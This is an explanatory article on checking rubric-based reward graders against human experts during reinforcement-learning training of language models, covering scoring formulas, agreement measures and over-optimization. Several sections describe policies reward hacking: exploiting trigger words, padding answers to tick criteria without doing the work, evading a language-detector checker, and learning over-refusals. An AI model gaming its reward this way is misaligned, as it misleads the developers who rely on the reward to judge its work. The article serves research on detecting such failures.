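# Re-validating rubric graders against experts on outputs from reinforcement learning checkpoints

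## Rubric graders as rewards, and what it means to check them again

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by scoring its answers to prompts and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score is called the reward. In mathematics and programming, a short program can compute it by comparing the final number with the known solution or running the code against tests. Most questions that people ask a doctor or a research supervisor have no such check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics as one way to extend the method to these questions.

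A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, usually specific to one prompt. A second language model, the grader, reads the prompt, the answer and the criteria, and marks each criterion as met or not met. Those marks add up to the reward. What the model being trained (the policy) learns about quality therefore depends on the grader's verdicts. Developers usually check those verdicts against a better judge's only once, before training starts. Re-validation repeats the check during training. Experts mark answers from successive saved copies of the policy, and researchers track how well the grader agrees with the experts as the reward rises.

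### From verdicts to a reward

*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a rubric for a prompt requesting an introduction to reinforcement learning. An answer earns 3 points for a complete step-by-step structure and 6 for explaining agent, environment and reward. It loses 7 points if it confuses the roles of environment and reward.

The usual way to turn such verdicts into one number is a normalized weighted sum, which Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write as

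r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where k is the number of criteria, wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the grader marks that criterion as met and 0 if not. The division puts a prompt with seven criteria on the same scale as a prompt with twenty. Gunjal and colleagues phrase faults positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so all their weights are positive: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall.

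Rubrics with negative points need a variant of the scoring formula. Zhou and colleagues subtract the points for each fault and divide by the positive points only. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead give credit for each fault the answer avoids and divide by the sum of the absolute weights. If an answer meets both positive criteria in the example but mixes up environment and reward, it scores (3 + 6 − 7)/9, or 0.22, under the first variant and 9/16, or 0.56, under the second. If the grader overlooks the mix-up, the answer scores 1 under both. The oversight therefore raises the reward by 0.78 under the first variant and 0.44 under the second, a difference that an agreement rate counting every verdict equally won't show.

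Gunjal and colleagues also tested a version in which the grader sees the whole rubric and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. This version gave their best results overall, but it produces no verdicts on individual criteria for an expert to compare, which makes it much harder to work out where a grader goes wrong.

The update itself is most often group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt the policy produces a group of answers, sixteen in the experiments of both Gunjal and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues. The grader scores all of them, and each answer i receives an advantage:

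Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The algorithm then raises the probability of the words in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest, with a cap on how far one update can move the policy. It uses the group's average reward as the expected reward, which older methods train another model to predict.

If the grader overscores all sixteen answers by the same amount, the error cancels out, but an error on only one answer does not. Suppose fifteen answers tie and a wrong verdict lifts the sixteenth above them. That answer's advantage is √15, about 3.9, whether the verdict added 0.3 or 0.03 to its reward, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the gap.

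### The check before training

HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, has the best-documented validation of a rubric grader. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of the same type, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 rubric criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades responses against them.

To test the grader, OpenAI had physicians mark answers too. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalyzed those marks in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The data contain 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one prompt, one answer and one criterion. Nearly all cases had exactly two physicians. The measure of agreement between grader and physicians was macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 values for the two possible verdicts. For each verdict, F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the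 cases in which grader and physician both give that verdict, FP those in which only the grader does, and FN those in which only the physician does. Macro-F1 therefore gives the rarer verdict as much weight as the common one. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a grader that marked everything as met would be right in 77% of comparisons but score only about 0.44.

GPT-4.1, the grader, scored 0.709 for agreement with physicians. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the conversation's theme, and disagreed on 22.5% of cases. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the grader's test on 3,000 of the cases and got 0.707, so the original figure seems reliable. On this evidence, the grader agrees with a physician about as well as a second physician does.

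That result is narrower than it sounds. The physicians marked only 34 criteria, which HealthBench reuses across many conversations, while most criteria in a typical rubric are specific to one conversation. The test also covers only one fixed set of answers.

A claim that a grader is "as good as a doctor" also depends on what each is measured against. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and had two physicians mark each answer. The two agreed on 75.6% of criteria, with a macro-F1 of 0.756. The team's chosen grader, the open model Qwen3.8-27B, reached 0.851, and all nine candidate graders scored higher than the physicians. But the graders were scored against labels in which a review group had already settled the physicians' disagreements, while the physicians were scored against each other's raw marks. *An evidence-traceable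 benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) handles this better. Three senior physicians mark the same criteria, and each is scored against the other two, with a fourth physician deciding where those two differ. The grader passes if its macro-F1 is no lower than the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its confidence interval includes their average.

Teams that train models against rubrics often do less to check their graders. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) chose its training grader using 40 answers from the untrained policy. Its standard was the majority view of three frontier models, a reference panel of stronger models used in place of experts. Mahmoud and colleagues also used a panel of three frontier models and answers from the policy before training, but they used far more answers, from 2,000 prompts. Their weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel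 on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. Their strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with it on about 92% in both fields.

That study compared the panel and the two training graders with experts in a separate test, using roughly 3,200 expert verdicts per field. The panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3 on macro-F1 (here out of 100). The answers in that test came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, with different prompts and rubrics, and Mahmoud and colleagues describe the test as evidence of general competence at grading rather than a check on their own policy's answers. No expert graded anything the policy wrote after training began.

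### Checking again, step by step

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the policy at a given training step, and on-policy answers are answers sampled from that copy. Re-validation measures the grader's agreement with experts on on-policy answers from later checkpoints. In outline:

1. **Fix the prompts.** They should be prompts that training doesn't use, and they stay the same for the whole run, along with their rubrics, the grader's version and its instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues followed 300 test prompts per field in this way, every 25 training steps, though with a reference panel in place of experts.
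2. **Sample answers at chosen checkpoints**, including step 0, the policy before any training. Sampling settings stay constant too.
3. **Have the grader and the experts mark the same criteria independently.** Experts should see neither the grader's verdicts nor which checkpoint an answer comes from. In *QUBRIC* (2026), annotators checked 100 verdicts with the existing labels and the reasoning behind them in view. The best grader there matched the annotators 86% of the time, and some of that may be people going along with what they had just read.
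4. **Give some answers to two experts**, at every checkpoint. Their agreement with each other shows how much agreement anyone could reasonably ask of the grader. One early measurement won't do, since that level can shift. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians rarely split on clearly good or clearly bad answers and often split on borderline ones (partly a matter of arithmetic, as they note), and training can change how many answers are borderline.
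5. **Compare each checkpoint with step 0.** A published figure such as HealthBench's 0.709 is a poor baseline, because it comes from other prompts, other answers and other physicians.

The comparison also needs an estimate of how much the grader's verdicts vary when it marks the same answers twice. Hisada and colleagues found that 7.3% of verdicts flipped when their grader re-marked the same answers against identical criteria. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, ran a similar test on ten answers and found repeat agreement of 98.3%. If a grader varies as much as the one Hisada and colleagues tested, a small dip at one checkpoint could easily be noise.

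Xie and colleagues also come closest to re-validating a grader. They trained a model on mathematics problems and took 100 answers from training steps 20 to 200, ten per checkpoint, with 664 criteria in total. Two members of the research team, not outside experts, marked every criterion independently of the training grader. The grader matched them on 89.3% of the criteria, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.76. Most studies can't show such good agreement between a grader and people on answers from the grader's own training run.

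But they pooled the ten checkpoints and give no figure for each one and none for step 0. The 89.3% could reflect a steady rate or a decline from the mid-nineties to the low eighties. Splitting the data by checkpoint wouldn't settle which, because each checkpoint has only about 66 criteria. The standard error would be roughly 4 percentage points if verdicts were independent, and it is larger because errors on the same answer tend to occur together. No published study seems to report experts' agreement with a rubric grader at each of many checkpoints. Most existing series use reference panels instead.

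### Reward, quality and agreement

Reward, quality and agreement can move in different directions, though they are easy to confuse. The reward is the sum of the grader's verdicts. Quality is an expert's judgment of the whole answer, including things no criterion mentions. Agreement is how often the grader and the expert give the same verdict on the same criterion.

Agreement can rise while the reward becomes less trustworthy. Call it a false positive when the grader marks a criterion as met and the expert marks it as not met, and a false negative when it is the other way round. Now take 100 criteria of equal positive weight, with invented numbers:

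| | Met, per expert | Met, per grader | False positives | False negatives | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 80% |
| Later checkpoint | 60 | 75 | 17 | 2 | 81% |

The reward rose by 25 points, of which the experts would credit only 10, yet agreement between the grader and the experts improved slightly. This happened because false positives and false negatives both reduce agreement but offset each other in the reward. They balanced at step 0, but by the later checkpoint almost all the errors favored the policy. An agreement rate alone would not show this, so a re-validation should count the two kinds of error separately. It should also separate criteria with negative points from the rest, because on those criteria a false negative is a fault the grader misses, which raises the reward.

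A policy can earn higher scores from the grader, and even meet more of the rubric's criteria, without its responses getting better overall. In the medical run with the strong grader, Mahmoud and colleagues had their three panel models compare the trained policy with the untrained one. When the models were given the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. Experts might have chosen differently from the models, but the result is a good reason to ask experts for an overall judgment as well as for their verdicts on criteria. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) collected both from three experts on each of 100 samples. Of the models tested, GPT-5-Thinking came closest to the experts' majority on overall preference, matching it 75.3% of the time.

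### Why a grader and an expert disagree

Grader error, where the grader misapplies a clear criterion, is the plainest cause of disagreement but not the only one. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted about 53,000 verdicts in which a training grader gave credit and the whole panel refused it. In the largest group, about a third of the verdicts, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one.

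Sometimes the criterion is the problem. Hisada and colleagues found a HealthBench rubric that both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping a medication, and another that deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions. Qi, Dickens and colleagues annotated rubrics from five benchmarks and, in *RIFT*, sorted the defects into eight types. A criterion can also seem clear until an answer only partly meets it, and then graders can reasonably disagree. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* found that model graders were stricter than experts on individual criteria, and attributed this to different readings of partial fulfillment.

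Better wording of the criteria would probably reduce disagreement only modestly. In the analysis by Borgohain and Mariathas, the criterion being graded explained only 3.6 to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, though the analysis covered just 34 criteria. Missing information in the conversation made more difference. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the prompt lacked context or was unclear, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain. This suggests leaving underspecified prompts out of a re-validation, or at least analyzing them separately.

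Experts also make mistakes. They skim, tire, or don't know a recent guideline. It is hard to say how often, because no physician in the HealthBench data marked the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined borderline breast biopsies and repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Differences between individual physicians accounted for just 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench verdicts, so a few unusually harsh or lenient markers don't explain the disagreements.

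Double marking separates these causes reasonably well. If two experts independently agree with each other but not with the grader, the grader is probably wrong, unless the answer misled both experts. If the experts disagree, either the criterion is unclear or one of them slipped, and a third expert who reads both sets of reasons can usually tell which. Grader errors call for a better grader or better grading instructions, and expert slips call for a clearer briefing. An unclear criterion needs new wording, which also changes the reward. The experts and the grader must therefore mark the earlier answers again under the new wording before anyone compares checkpoints.

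## Why training can make an unchanged grader less accurate

A grader's agreement with experts is an average over some set of answers. Training doesn't touch the grader, but it changes the answers, so the average can move even though the grader would still give every old answer the same verdict. The argument that it moves down has four premises:

1. Some of the grader's errors are systematic, meaning that they depend on something in the prompt or the answer.
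2. The policy can write answers that trigger those errors.
3. Such answers earn at least as much reward as good ones.
4. Training makes high-reward answers more likely.

If all four conditions hold, false positives make up a growing share of the policy's outputs. But any of them can fail, and several research teams have deliberately built faulty graders to see what happens.

### Random errors and systematic errors

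An obvious objection is that a grader's mistakes may be plain noise. If wrong verdicts fall at random, no way of answering attracts them and the policy has nothing to exploit. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, set out the arithmetic behind this. It needs two quantities. Sensitivity is the share of expert-passed criteria that the grader also passes, and specificity is the share of expert-failed criteria that the grader also fails. Take an answer with a single criterion. If errors depend on nothing except whether the answer is good, a good answer earns the sensitivity on average and a bad one earns 1 − specificity. The gap between them is

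J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

With a perfect grader, the gap in average reward between good and bad answers is 1. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, the gap is 0.7. Good answers still get a higher reward on average, so the policy learns the right thing, but from a weaker signal.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a controlled experiment. The models had to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check such answers exactly, so the study needed neither experts nor a reference panel. The team built errors into the checker and trained two models for up to 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. Both models started at roughly 20% accuracy.

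| Error built into the checker | Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy after training | OLMo3-7B, accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails right answers that use a common formula bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
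| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors did less damage than systematic false positives, but OLMo3-7B still dropped from 93.5% to 80.0% with them. Gupta and Joshi also report a case in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers flipped 30% of the rewards, even though J was still 0.4, which in theory should only slow learning. Random errors don't depend on the policy's answers, so they don't become more frequent during training, and the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

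Systematic false positives do multiply during training. When the checker passed near misses, the share of wrong answers it passed rose to almost 100% by about step 50, so its specificity fell to nearly zero even though the checker itself had not changed. Training then stalled, because answers that all earn the same reward have no advantage over one another.

Real rubric graders probably make both kinds of error. Some verdicts flipped when Hisada and colleagues re-ran their grader, which looks like noise. Mahmoud and colleagues' graders gave credit for half of a two-part criterion, and that looks like a pattern a policy could learn.

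### What the policy can reach, and what it earns

Training can only reinforce answers that the policy samples. Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model that had already learned to follow instructions. It never wrote "python" during training, although the checker would have given full reward for it, and its accuracy rose as if the checker had been sound.

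To see what decides the outcome, the researchers trained OLMo3-7B many times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. For each phrase, they measured how often the untrained model used it and the average advantage, under the exact checker, of the answers containing it. They call this average the conditional advantage. It is negative if answers with the phrase tend to be worse than the others.

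The phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. Rewarding it led the model to repeat its instructions instead of answering, and accuracy was 2%. The phrase "let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage (−0.14) but appeared in only 5.9% of answers. In the run that rewarded it, the model learned to answer correctly without the phrase and reached 89% accuracy. The phrase "to the result" was common (12.1%) and was associated with good answers (+0.27), and accuracy plateaued at 68% when it was rewarded. A developer can check a phrase's frequency and conditional advantage before training. Error patterns that are already common in the untrained policy's bad answers are the most concerning.

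The overall error rate is a much poorer guide. The team halved the range of near misses that the checker tolerated, so that it passed only near misses on one side of the true value. The checker then made fewer errors at the start of training, but the policy ended up worse.

Whether a policy exploits a grader's error also depends on how much reward the error gives. When the checker passed "python" answers only half the time, the policy no longer exploited the trigger, and training went almost as well as with a sound checker. A correct sum always earned 1, while the trigger earned 0.5 on average. A policy may exploit errors in a rubric grader more readily, because the alternative is honestly meeting one criterion rather than writing a good answer as a whole. If claiming to have checked for drug interactions earns the same points as checking for them, and is easier to write, the claim can spread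 through answers that are otherwise fine.

Grader error does not always grow during training. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi describe a programming study in which faulty tests passed wrong code, but the share of such passes did not grow over 800 training steps. In another study they describe, researchers planted eight biases in rubric graders. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, but did not exploit the other two. Gupta and Joshi treat growing error during training as mostly a hypothesis for checkers that compare answers with a reference. For rubric graders, it is reasonable to expect error to grow, but it may not do so in a particular run.

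### Agreement can fall while answers improve

Many training setups subtract a penalty for drifting away from the untrained policy. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over the trained policy's answers, of log(new probability / old probability). Suppose training maximizes the average reward minus β times this divergence. The best policy then has a simple form, from which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, start their analysis:

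new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

A smaller β means a weaker penalty and harder optimization. Real runs rarely reach this optimum and some use no penalty, but 1/β is still a fair stand-in for how far training has gone. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that a penalty affected quality in much the same way as stopping training earlier, though they caution that this could depend on their training settings.

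In an invented example, 30% of a policy's answers to a prompt are good and pass, 10% are bad but pass, and 60% are bad and fail. A pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0. If exp(1/β) is 9, which makes 1/β about 2.2, the three groups have weights of 0.30 × 9 = 2.7, 0.10 × 9 = 0.9 and 0.60 × 1 = 0.6. Dividing each weight by their total, 4.2, gives the new policy's shares.

| | Before training | After training |
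|---|---|---|
| Good, passed | 30% | 64% |
| Bad, passed | 10% | 21% |
| Bad, failed | 60% | 14% |
| Pass rate | 40% | 86% |
| Agreement with experts | 90% | 79% |
| Specificity | 86% | 40% |

Agreement has dropped by 11 points and specificity by more than half, yet the policy gives good answers more than twice as often. Training has removed most of the bad answers that the grader could detect, so those that remain are mainly ones it can't. Three in four passed answers are good in both columns, so a pass is as reliable as it was before. Further training against the grader would lower agreement to 75% and specificity to zero, while raising the share of good answers to 75%.

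Lower agreement between the grader and an expert at a later checkpoint does not by itself show that the policy has become worse. Answers get worse in this setup only if bad answers receive higher rewards than good ones.

### Agreement can fall because answers get worse

Now the three groups stay the same but the rewards change. Good answers score 0.8 because they honestly leave out something the rubric asks for. The 10% that wrongly passed before are padded answers that mention every criterion without doing the work, and they score 1.0, while the rest score 0.

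| 1/β | Average reward | Good | Padded | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 53% | 26% | 21% |
| 3.2 | 0.80 | 56% | 35% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.94 | 29% | 71% | under 0.1% |

The reward rises with each row of the table, but the share of good answers rises from 30% to 56% and then falls back to 29%. This is over-optimization, in which the reward keeps rising after the quality it is meant to measure starts to fall.

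The turning point follows from the formula, because as 1/β increases, a group's share grows if its reward is above the policy's current average and shrinks if it is below. The share of good answers grows while the policy is mostly producing worse ones, then starts to shrink when the average reward passes 0.8. The share of padded answers grows from the start. Experts would therefore see the grader's errors increase well before they saw quality fall.

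Gao and colleagues measured curves of this shape for the learned reward models in use at the time, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the humans. The team trained smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences. They then optimized policies against the small models and scored the answers with the large one. For reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed

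R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are fitted constants. The score rises from its starting value, peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then declines. Larger imitators had a smaller b and nearly the same a, so their policies could train further before quality turned. A later study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the formula also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

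The 2022 results also bear on the objection about random errors. Suppose the imitator's score is the true score X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. When the imitator's score rises by one point, the expected true score rises by Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)). That fraction is less than 1 but always positive, so this kind of noise makes the reward overstate gains in quality but never makes expected quality fall as the reward rises. Quality did fall, and Gao and colleagues thought the main reason was that optimized answers no longer resembled those the imitators were trained on. A rubric grader isn't trained on earlier policy answers, so this explanation applies to it only loosely. But people write criteria with some range of answers in mind, and a policy can also start producing answers outside that range.

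### Errors among the best answers

In the last row of the padding table, the answers that score 0 have almost disappeared, so how well the grader recognized them no longer matters. Zhang and colleagues generalize this result. They describe each answer by its true rank among the untrained policy's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and assume that the grader uses the same range of scores but may put answers in the wrong order. In the trained policy, an answer that the grader ranks at u has a weight proportional to exp(u/β). When 1/β is 10, an answer that the grader ranks at the 95th percentile has about 8,100 times the weight of one at the 5th.

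Where the grader makes errors therefore matters far more than how often it makes them. If it reverses the order of the worst 40% of answers, hard optimization still leads to the best answer, but if it reverses the best 40%, the same optimization leads to the answer at the 60th percentile, which the grader now ranks first. The damage may not show early in training.

Their experiment suggests that rubrics are least accurate when comparing the best answers. They took pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts and checked whether the rubric score picked the answer that GPT-4.1 preferred. GPT-4.1 had also written the rubrics, GPT-4.1-mini applied them during training, and no experts took part. On pairs from the untrained base model, the rubric matched GPT-4.1's preference 66.2% of the time. On pairs from Qwen3-8B, a much stronger model of the same size, it matched only 40.3% of the time. This drop partly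 reflects ties, which counted as misses and are common between good answers. Rewriting the rubrics to separate four pairs of very strong answers raised the match rate to 49.2% on the Qwen3-8B pairs and 68.9% on the base model pairs.

A grader can also become less accurate without the policy exploiting it. As the policy improves, its answers become harder to tell apart, so a rubric that separated poor answers from decent ones has fewer differences to detect. A check before training therefore provides little evidence of the grader's accuracy at the end of a run, because the untrained policy rarely produces the answers that will matter most.

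### When agreement rises instead

False negatives have the opposite effect. The policy gets no reward for a good answer that the grader wrongly fails, so it gives fewer such answers and these errors become rarer in the sample. Suppose 30% of answers are good and pass, 20% are good but fail, and 50% are bad and fail. With the same factor of 9, agreement rises from 80% to 94% and sensitivity from 60% to 93%. The grader still fails the same kind of good answers, but they now make up only 6% of the total.

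Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case, a checker that failed every correct answer written in English. At first the checker rejected almost all correct answers. Qwen3-1.7B then learned to do its math in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B learned to insert repeated words that confused the language detector. The false-negative rate dropped quickly in both cases and accuracy recovered after a delay.

Which effect is stronger depends largely on the errors a grader starts with. Gupta and Joshi break down the errors of the weak grader in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, measured against that study's reference panel. False positives made up 10.3% of medical verdicts and false negatives 6.8%, while in science the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. Agreement had more room to fall than to rise, which fits the worsening the panel later found in medicine.

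Rising agreement is not always an improvement either. Answering a sum in Chinese was harmless, but the answers that disappear during training may be ones that experts would have wanted.

### Which errors carry over to new prompts

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied what a policy learns from its grader that carries over to questions outside its training set. Their main experiments included 814 training runs with two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The policy had to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". It earned 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one the grader rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". Each run trained the policy on 750 questions for 120 steps, with a KL penalty, and tested it on about 750 others. The graders included an answer key, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and five open models not much larger than the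 policies. The study used the answer key plus an audit by Sonnet to determine which answers were actually correct. Crowd workers, who were not subject experts, agreed with that audit on 93% of the items they could settle.

The policy memorized individual wrong answers that its grader rewarded, so the grader's extra errors mostly did not carry over to new questions. On training questions, the policy's own grader accepted its wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other graders did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points, about 9% as large.

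One of their graders accepted a fixed 35% of wrong question-and-answer pairs, chosen by a scrambling function that no policy could predict. After training, it accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers on training questions but only 35–36% on new ones, the rate expected by chance. The objection about random errors therefore holds only for noise that changes at every marking. A policy can exploit an arbitrary error that the grader repeats, as long as the same question keeps coming back. Seeing a question a second time was enough to add 12 percentage points to the share of wrong answers the grader accepted.

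A re-validation that uses only held-out prompts would miss these errors. Held-out prompts are still the right choice for judging how good the policy has become, but experts also need to grade some answers to training prompts to check whether the reward curve is believable.

Correct verdicts didn't carry over much to new questions either. Policies trained with the answer key, with Sonnet or with a grader that could see the reference answer were no better at choosing which new questions to answer than the untrained model was when it sampled 32 answers to each question and abstained where they disagreed most. The graders' knowledge added about one correct answer in a hundred.

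A grader's tendency to reject one kind of answer did carry over. Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 12 of them correctly. A strict version of the Qwen3.5-9B grader rejected 11 of those 12 answers. After training, the policy said "I don't know" to 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had known, none of which had appeared in training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the policy got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it still had the knowledge.

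To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied a grader's verdicts and changed only the 12 in question. With a grader about as lenient as the answer key, accepting all 12 led the policy to refuse 5% of the unseen former-state capitals, and rejecting all 12 raised that to 90%. At the strict setting, Llama also refused 62–95% of the former-state capitals that its own grader would have accepted.

Ordinary monitoring would probably not catch this. These policies withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 questions, about the same as the 26.6 withheld by policies that abstained equally often after random rejections, but they withheld them in particular categories. Checking agreement between the grader and experts on criteria could miss it too, because a refusal leaves no correct answer for the grader to reject. Experts would have to count refusals separately for each kind of prompt.

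Using several graders did not help. A majority vote of five models eliminated 85% of the category for Qwen and 95% for Llama, because the models tended to reject the same correct answers. Re-validation with a reference panel carries a similar risk, since a panel that shares the training grader's errors will show good agreement with it. Yue and Vance had more success without an outside grader. They sampled 32 answers from the policy before training, then rewarded it for giving the answer that at least 20 of those samples agreed on, or for abstaining when no answer reached that number. This scored within 0.2 points of the answer key on a 100-point scale, averaged across models and datasets, and lost only about a tenth of the capitals. It's hard to see how to count votes among long answers that differ in every sentence, though.

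The 9% figure for rewarded wrong answers should not reassure anyone who trains against rubrics. When a grader rewarded longer answers, the policies also gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs, and 67% of the effect carried over. A grader can reward little besides content in a short factual answer, but in a page of medical advice it can also reward length, headings, caveats and a confident tone. The study did not test long answers like these, and its KL penalty kept the policies close to where they started. Without the penalty, between 22% and 94% of answers to new questions changed.

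## Measuring agreement when the share of good answers rises

As a policy improves, its answers meet more of the criteria. The share of criteria that experts mark as met, called the prevalence, might rise from 50% at step 0 to 90% late in training. Most measures of agreement depend on the prevalence as well as on the grader's error rates, so they can change between checkpoints even if the error rates stay the same. Some also barely change when the error rates get much worse.

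### The measures and their formulas

All the measures come from a two-by-two table of verdicts. TP is the share of criteria that the grader and the expert both mark as met, TN is the share that both mark as not met, and FP and FN are the shares of false positives and false negatives. The four add up to 1. The prevalence is p = TP + FN, and the grader's pass rate is g = TP + FP.

| Measure | Formula |
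|---|---|
| Raw agreement | TP + TN |
| Cohen's kappa | (agreement − e) / (1 − e), where e = pg + (1 − p)(1 − g) |
| Gwet's AC1 | (agreement − e) / (1 − e), where e = 2m(1 − m) and m = (p + g) / 2 |
| Macro-F1 | average of 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) and 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) |
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) |
| Youden's J | sensitivity + specificity − 1 |

Kappa and AC1 both subtract e, the agreement expected by chance, but estimate it differently. The need for this correction is clearest at high prevalence. If experts mark 95% of criteria as met and a grader passes a random 95% without reading the answers, they still agree on 90.5% of criteria. *chance corrected agreement* (2022), a demonstration in R, covers prevalences from 1 in 1,000 to 999 in 1,000. Raw agreement between random raters approaches 100% at both extremes, while kappa stays at zero.

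### One grader at three checkpoints

The figures below are invented, and counts are per 100 criteria. Only the prevalence changes between A and B. In C, the grader also catches half as many of the failures.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Both mark as met | 45 | 81 | 81 |
| False negatives | 5 | 9 | 9 |
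| False positives | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Both mark as not met | 40 | 8 | 4 |
| **Raw agreement** | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| **Kappa** | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| **AC1** | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| **Macro-F1** | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| **Youden's J** | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Kappa and macro-F1 fall from A to B although the grader's error rates are the same. Raw agreement is the same in A and C although the grader misses most failures in C. Failures are so rare in C that missing more of them lowers raw agreement by only 4 points. AC1 is even higher in C than in A. Of the five measures, only J stays the same from A to B and drops in C.

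A macro-F1 score therefore depends on the set of answers being graded. HealthBench's 0.709 comes from answers with a prevalence of 77%, and the same grader could score well above or below that on a later checkpoint even if it made errors at the same rate.

### Kappa's prevalence problem

Written in terms of J, kappa is

kappa = 2p(1 − p)J / (p(1 − g) + g(1 − p))

At a prevalence of 50%, kappa equals J. For the grader in A and B, kappa is 0.63 at a prevalence of 30%, peaks at about 0.71 near 60%, and falls to 0.53 at 90% and 0.21 at 98%. If a policy improved steadily across that range, kappa would rise and then fall even though nothing was wrong at any point. The curves in *High Agreement and High Prevalence* also show the problem becoming visible above a prevalence of about 60%.

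Feinstein and Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa in 1990. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) illustrates both with tables of 100 cases. In the first, two pairs of raters each agree on 85 cases, but kappa is 0.70 for the pair that says yes about half the time and 0.32 for the pair that says yes to nearly everything.

The second paradox is that kappa can be higher when two raters differ more in how often they say yes. Suppose two pairs of raters each agree on 60 cases. In the first pair, the raters say yes to 60 and 70 cases, and kappa is 0.13. In the second, they say yes to 60 and 30 cases, and kappa is 0.26. This paradox is more worrying for re-validation than the first, because a grader that passes twice as many criteria as the experts can get a higher kappa than one that passes about as many as they do.

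Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting agreement on positive cases and agreement on negative cases separately. These two measures have the same formulas as the two F1 values, so macro-F1 averages the numbers they wanted to keep apart. In the table above, F1 for "met" goes from 0.86 to 0.94 to 0.92, while F1 for "not met" goes from 0.84 to 0.59 to 0.35. Reporting the values separately shows that the problem is in the "not met" grades, but F1 for those grades still falls from A to B.

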